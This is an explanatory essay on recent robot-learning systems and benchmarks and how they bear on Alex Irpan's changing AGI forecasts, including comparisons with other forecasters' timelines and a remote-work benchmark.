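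The same model has worked on car production lines in Hungary and Germany. In the trial, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A second model kept track of the overall job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials or how long the work took. If the 96% applies to each bracket, the robot would place ten in a row without a mistake about two times in three.

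π0.7 is less reliable on unfamiliar work, succeeding 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that hasn't done them before. Longer new jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, are too complex for it to do from a single request, so a person has to talk it through the steps. Ai and colleagues can then train a planning model on those instructions so that the robot can do the job alone.

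Robots also remain slow. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four publicly available models on a real robot arm at Positronic Robotics. The best took about seven times as long per operation as a person controlling the same kind of arm. The newest Google and Physical Intelligence models might be faster, but a success rate alone wouldn't show that. Arkhangelskiy also points out that robot studies typically run fewer than 25 trials per condition and rarely give confidence intervals.

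Simulated benchmarks aren't a reliable substitute. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), π0.5 scored 97% on one popular benchmark and 41% on another after the same kind of additional training. Results on real robots also depend on the setup. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that moving the camera, or changing where the robot and objects start, usually hurts performance more than changing the lighting or background.

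易 (2026) reported in *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？* that, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, many robotics researchers were asking whether general-purpose models would replace robot-specific ones.

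## How does the robot work bear on Irpan's AGI forecasts?

Irpan has made three forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Google published RT-1 and RT-2 between the second, in August 2020, and the third, in January 2024, but his 2024 post doesn't mention either model. Any claim that they changed his forecast is therefore an inference.

| Chance of AGI | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
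| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 | by 2028 |
| 25% | not given | not given | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 | by 2070 |

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) says he chose the years, and how far to move them, by gut feeling. He thought readers would find his reasons for changing his mind more useful than the dates.

In 2015, Irpan gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving in the five years after 2045 and another 40% in the following twenty, a split he later called "absurdly skewed". His 2020 forecast still jumped from about 0.7% a year before 2035 to 4% a year in the decade after. The 2024 forecast is much smoother, at about 2% a year until 2035 and 2.5% a year from then until 2045. It raised the chance of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 25% but didn't change the date by which he gave even odds.

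If 2028 ends without AGI, the 2024 figures also imply new odds for the later dates. Removing the 10% chance assigned to AGI by then leaves 90%, so the chance of AGI by 2035 becomes (25 − 10)/90, or about 17%, and the chance by 2045 becomes (50 − 10)/90, or about 44%. His even-odds date would move only from 2045 to about 2048. This unrealistically assumes that he learns nothing else in the meantime. If AGI failed to arrive because larger models had stopped improving, he would presumably push the dates back much further.

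### Why he moved the dates

In his 2024 forecast, Irpan weighs two views. The first, the scaling hypothesis, is that larger models, more data and more computing power are enough to reach AGI. The second is that scaling matters but will stop working before AGI, and that researchers will then need ideas far from current methods, which will take a long time to find. He thinks the evidence favors scaling. He moved only the early dates because he doesn't expect AGI to take very long if scaling keeps working, but thinks it will take a while if scaling stops.

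He also estimates how much of the progress toward AGI comes from computing power, and attributes the rest to better ideas. His figure for computing power was 50% in 2015, 65% in 2020 and 80% in 2024. He calls the split a "horrid simplification", because better ideas let researchers get more out of their hardware and more hardware lets them try more ideas. The split still affects his forecast dates. In 2020 he argued that the supply of ideas is limited by the size of the research community, while the supply of hardware is driven by worldwide consumer demand, which is a much stronger force.

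Irpan's other big reason in 2020 was that human labels looked less necessary than he had thought, at least for language. He had expected the need for them to hold the field back, since scaling studies of the time suggested that a model ten times larger needed between 4 and 50 times as much data. But OpenAI's language model GPT-3 then learned a wide range of skills from web text that nobody had checked sentence by sentence. He warned that other kinds of data might not work so well.

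In the same post he wrote the most believable story he could of AGI arriving soon. Someone builds a very useful product on a large model, and the revenue pays for more hardware to train a larger model. He judged this unlikely because so much had to go right. By 2024, after ChatGPT, he wrote that everything he had thought unlikely had come true.

Irpan also guessed wrongly in 2020 that getting a next-word predictor to follow a user's intent would be very difficult. Fine-tuning on examples of instructions was enough, and it let a small model outperform an untuned one about a hundred times its size.

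These are nearly all arguments about language models. Robots come up mainly where Irpan discusses what could go wrong.

### What he says about robots

In his 2024 post, Irpan adds that imitation makes better use of computing power than reinforcement learning, which helps explain why robotics moved toward it. He still speaks favorably of Q-Transformer, a 2023 system he worked on that uses a transformer to estimate how much reward will follow each possible movement. Like RT-1, it divides movements into bins, but it can learn from failed runs as well as successful demonstrations.

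Irpan's experience in robotics also makes him less worried about measuring AI progress. By 2024, many surprising language model results made people suspect that the test questions had leaked into the training data. Irpan expected this problem to be "annoying rather than existential". He wrote that robot learning's benchmarks had been expensive and bad since 2016, and that the field had made progress anyway.

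Irpan's most relevant remark for his AGI forecast is in an appendix, where he answers four objections to the scaling hypothesis. One objection is that AGI needs physical data. His definition of AGI includes some physical work, but models train mostly on text, images and recordings rather than data from a robot or body acting in the world. If progress depends on scaling up data, a shortage of physical data could stop it.

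Irpan accepts part of this. He thinks a lack of physical data probably does limit how well AI performs real-world tasks. He points to shared datasets such as Open X-Embodiment, which he concedes might be too small, but says models could generate the rest of the data. He cites Universal Policies, a 2023 project in which one model generates a video of a task being done and a second works out the movements that would produce it. He doesn't think a model needs touch or a body to become intelligent, and had already written in 2020 that "you arguably only need text to pretend to be human".

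Irpan doesn't estimate how much generated data robots would need, or how good it would have to be. He acknowledges that his wider forecast has the same weakness. He thought language models had already used nearly all of the public internet, so further scaling would rely heavily on model-generated text.

### AutoRT

Irpan had worked on the data shortage himself. He co-led AutoRT, a Google DeepMind project that used existing models to decide what robots should practice. It was published in the same month as the forecast.

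An AutoRT robot drove around an office building looking for objects it could handle. A vision-language model described what the camera saw, and a language model proposed tasks that suited the scene. The language model then checked its proposals against written rules, which the team called a robot constitution. The rules excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, along with anything too hard for a robot with one arm. The robot attempted the remaining tasks under the control of a person, a simple script or RT-2.

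Over seven months, AutoRT used up to 20 robots at once to collect about 77,000 runs covering some 6,650 different instructions. That is about 11,000 runs a month, compared with 7,600 demonstrations a month from RT-1's 13 robots. Each robot therefore produced data at roughly the same rate, but the data was more varied, with about nine times as many instructions as RT-1 had.

Quality suffered, however, because most of the runs came from the scripted routine, which failed far more often than a human operator did. RT-2 handled only a small share of the runs and usually failed too. AutoRT showed that models can take over generating tasks and matching them to a scene. It did much less to replace the people who show a robot how to do those tasks successfully, so it supports only part of Irpan's answer to the objection.

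Irpan says he co-led the project because he wanted to explore what large general-purpose models for robots would look like and wanted more physical data. He wanted both because he would much rather have a dumb physical assistant than a superintelligent software one, which he thought would be helpful but more concerning.

### Does RT-2 fit the scaling hypothesis?

RT-2's results on unfamiliar tasks look like a robot version of what impressed Irpan about GPT-3. Web data improved those results without anyone recording more demonstrations. This is valuable because demonstrations are an especially hard kind of label to collect.

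The result also matches a view Irpan expressed in 2020, before either paper. He described computer vision as a tool and robotics as its application, and credited better vision with many of the promising results in robot learning. RT-2 extended this pattern from vision to language.

The robot work also fits Irpan's changing view of transfer learning. In 2018 he called it the future of RL, but in 2020 he counted its slow progress as a reason not to shorten his forecast too much. By 2024 he thought large pretrained models had made specialized transfer methods obsolete. RT-2 is a good example of that change, though he doesn't use it as one.

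But RT-2 did not learn new motions from web data, which supports the objection about physical data. The web data helped the robot choose what to do but not how to move, which is close to the distinction Irpan draws between intelligence and performance.

Later systems have narrowed that gap by training on far more robot data. Some of π0.7's data came from other policies' runs, the kind of model-generated data Irpan hoped for. But π0.7 also needed large numbers of human demonstrations, so it doesn't show that model-generated data alone can make up for the shortage.

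### Physical work in the definition of AGI

Irpan later clarified that AGI could mean doing either all the work of 95% of people or 95% of everyone's work. Software alone would meet neither definition, because construction, farming, cleaning, nursing and other physical jobs account for far more than 5% of economically valuable work.

His 10% chance of AGI by 2028 is therefore a forecast about robots as well as software. About two years remain, and robots are still slow, and they are unreliable at unfamiliar tasks. They wouldn't have to be common by 2028, because the definition concerns what AI can do, but they would have to be able to do most of what a plumber or a nurse does by hand.

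Fast progress in software could speed up progress in robotics. In 2020 Irpan argued that forecasters underestimate how much research tools will improve, and that the improvements multiply, so ten tools that each become 1.26 times better give a tenfold gain overall. He applied this to robotics, where one way to train a robot is in simulations with randomly varied physics and appearance. A programmer has to think of each variation and write the code for it, and Irpan thought a model that wrote the code quickly would make the method much more promising. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so this part of his argument looks stronger than it did. Faster coding might bring the date for robots closer to the date for software, but it doesn't imply that the two will coincide.

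Neither forecast gives a separate date for AI that can do all desk work, so a reader can't tell how much of the remaining probability reflects doubts about robots rather than doubts about scaling in general.

### What he has written since

The January 2024 dates appear to be Irpan's latest. Several of his later posts discuss AI progress without revising them.

In *late o1 thoughts*, Irpan (2024) discusses a language model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. He saw this as a new way to use computing power. In an earlier study of the board game Hex, a player could make up for ten times less training by doing about 15 times more computation during play. This tradeoff is favorable because training takes far more computation than a single game. He expected it to be much less favorable on messier problems but thought it was well worth checking. If anything, this favors the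 scaling hypothesis, since it gives extra hardware another use.

In the same post, Irpan expressed unease about the return of reinforcement learning (RL). He guessed that an AGI trained mostly on known right answers would be 5 to 50 times more likely to be aligned (to pursue the goals its makers intended) than an equally capable one trained mostly by RL.

In *Who is AI For?*, Irpan (2025) argues that developers concentrate on mathematics and code because results there are easy to check. He doesn't extend the argument to robots, but it applies to them too. A computer can check a program in seconds, while RT-2's evaluation took about 6,000 physical trials. If progress is fastest where results are easiest to check, physical work will probably be among the last parts of his definition of AGI to be met.

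In March 2026 Irpan wrote that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, even for people who think such weapons should exist. That August he wrote that he saw no obvious signs of AI slowing down. He gave no date for AGI in either post.

### How his dates compare with current ones

Other forecasters now expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a more formal method than Irpan's gut feeling. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the group's model, which originally predicted the arrival of an "Automated Coder" from the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

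That update shortened the group's dates only slightly. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in November 2026, shortened them sharply and gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Irpan's figure is 10% by 2028.

The two forecasts are for different milestones. The AI Futures Project's milestone requires more skill, since AI must beat the best experts and not just match people in general. But it covers only cognitive tasks, so AI could reach it while robots still struggled with laundry. Someone who expects physical work to lag by several years could accept the group's forecast and still think Irpan's 10% is about right. Irpan's number is also almost three years old, and he might well give a different one today.

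The Remote Labor Index directly measures how well AI agents do paid work, using the share of real freelance projects they complete at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The rise is very fast, but the index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer, so even a perfect score would leave out the physical jobs that Irpan's definition of AGI includes.
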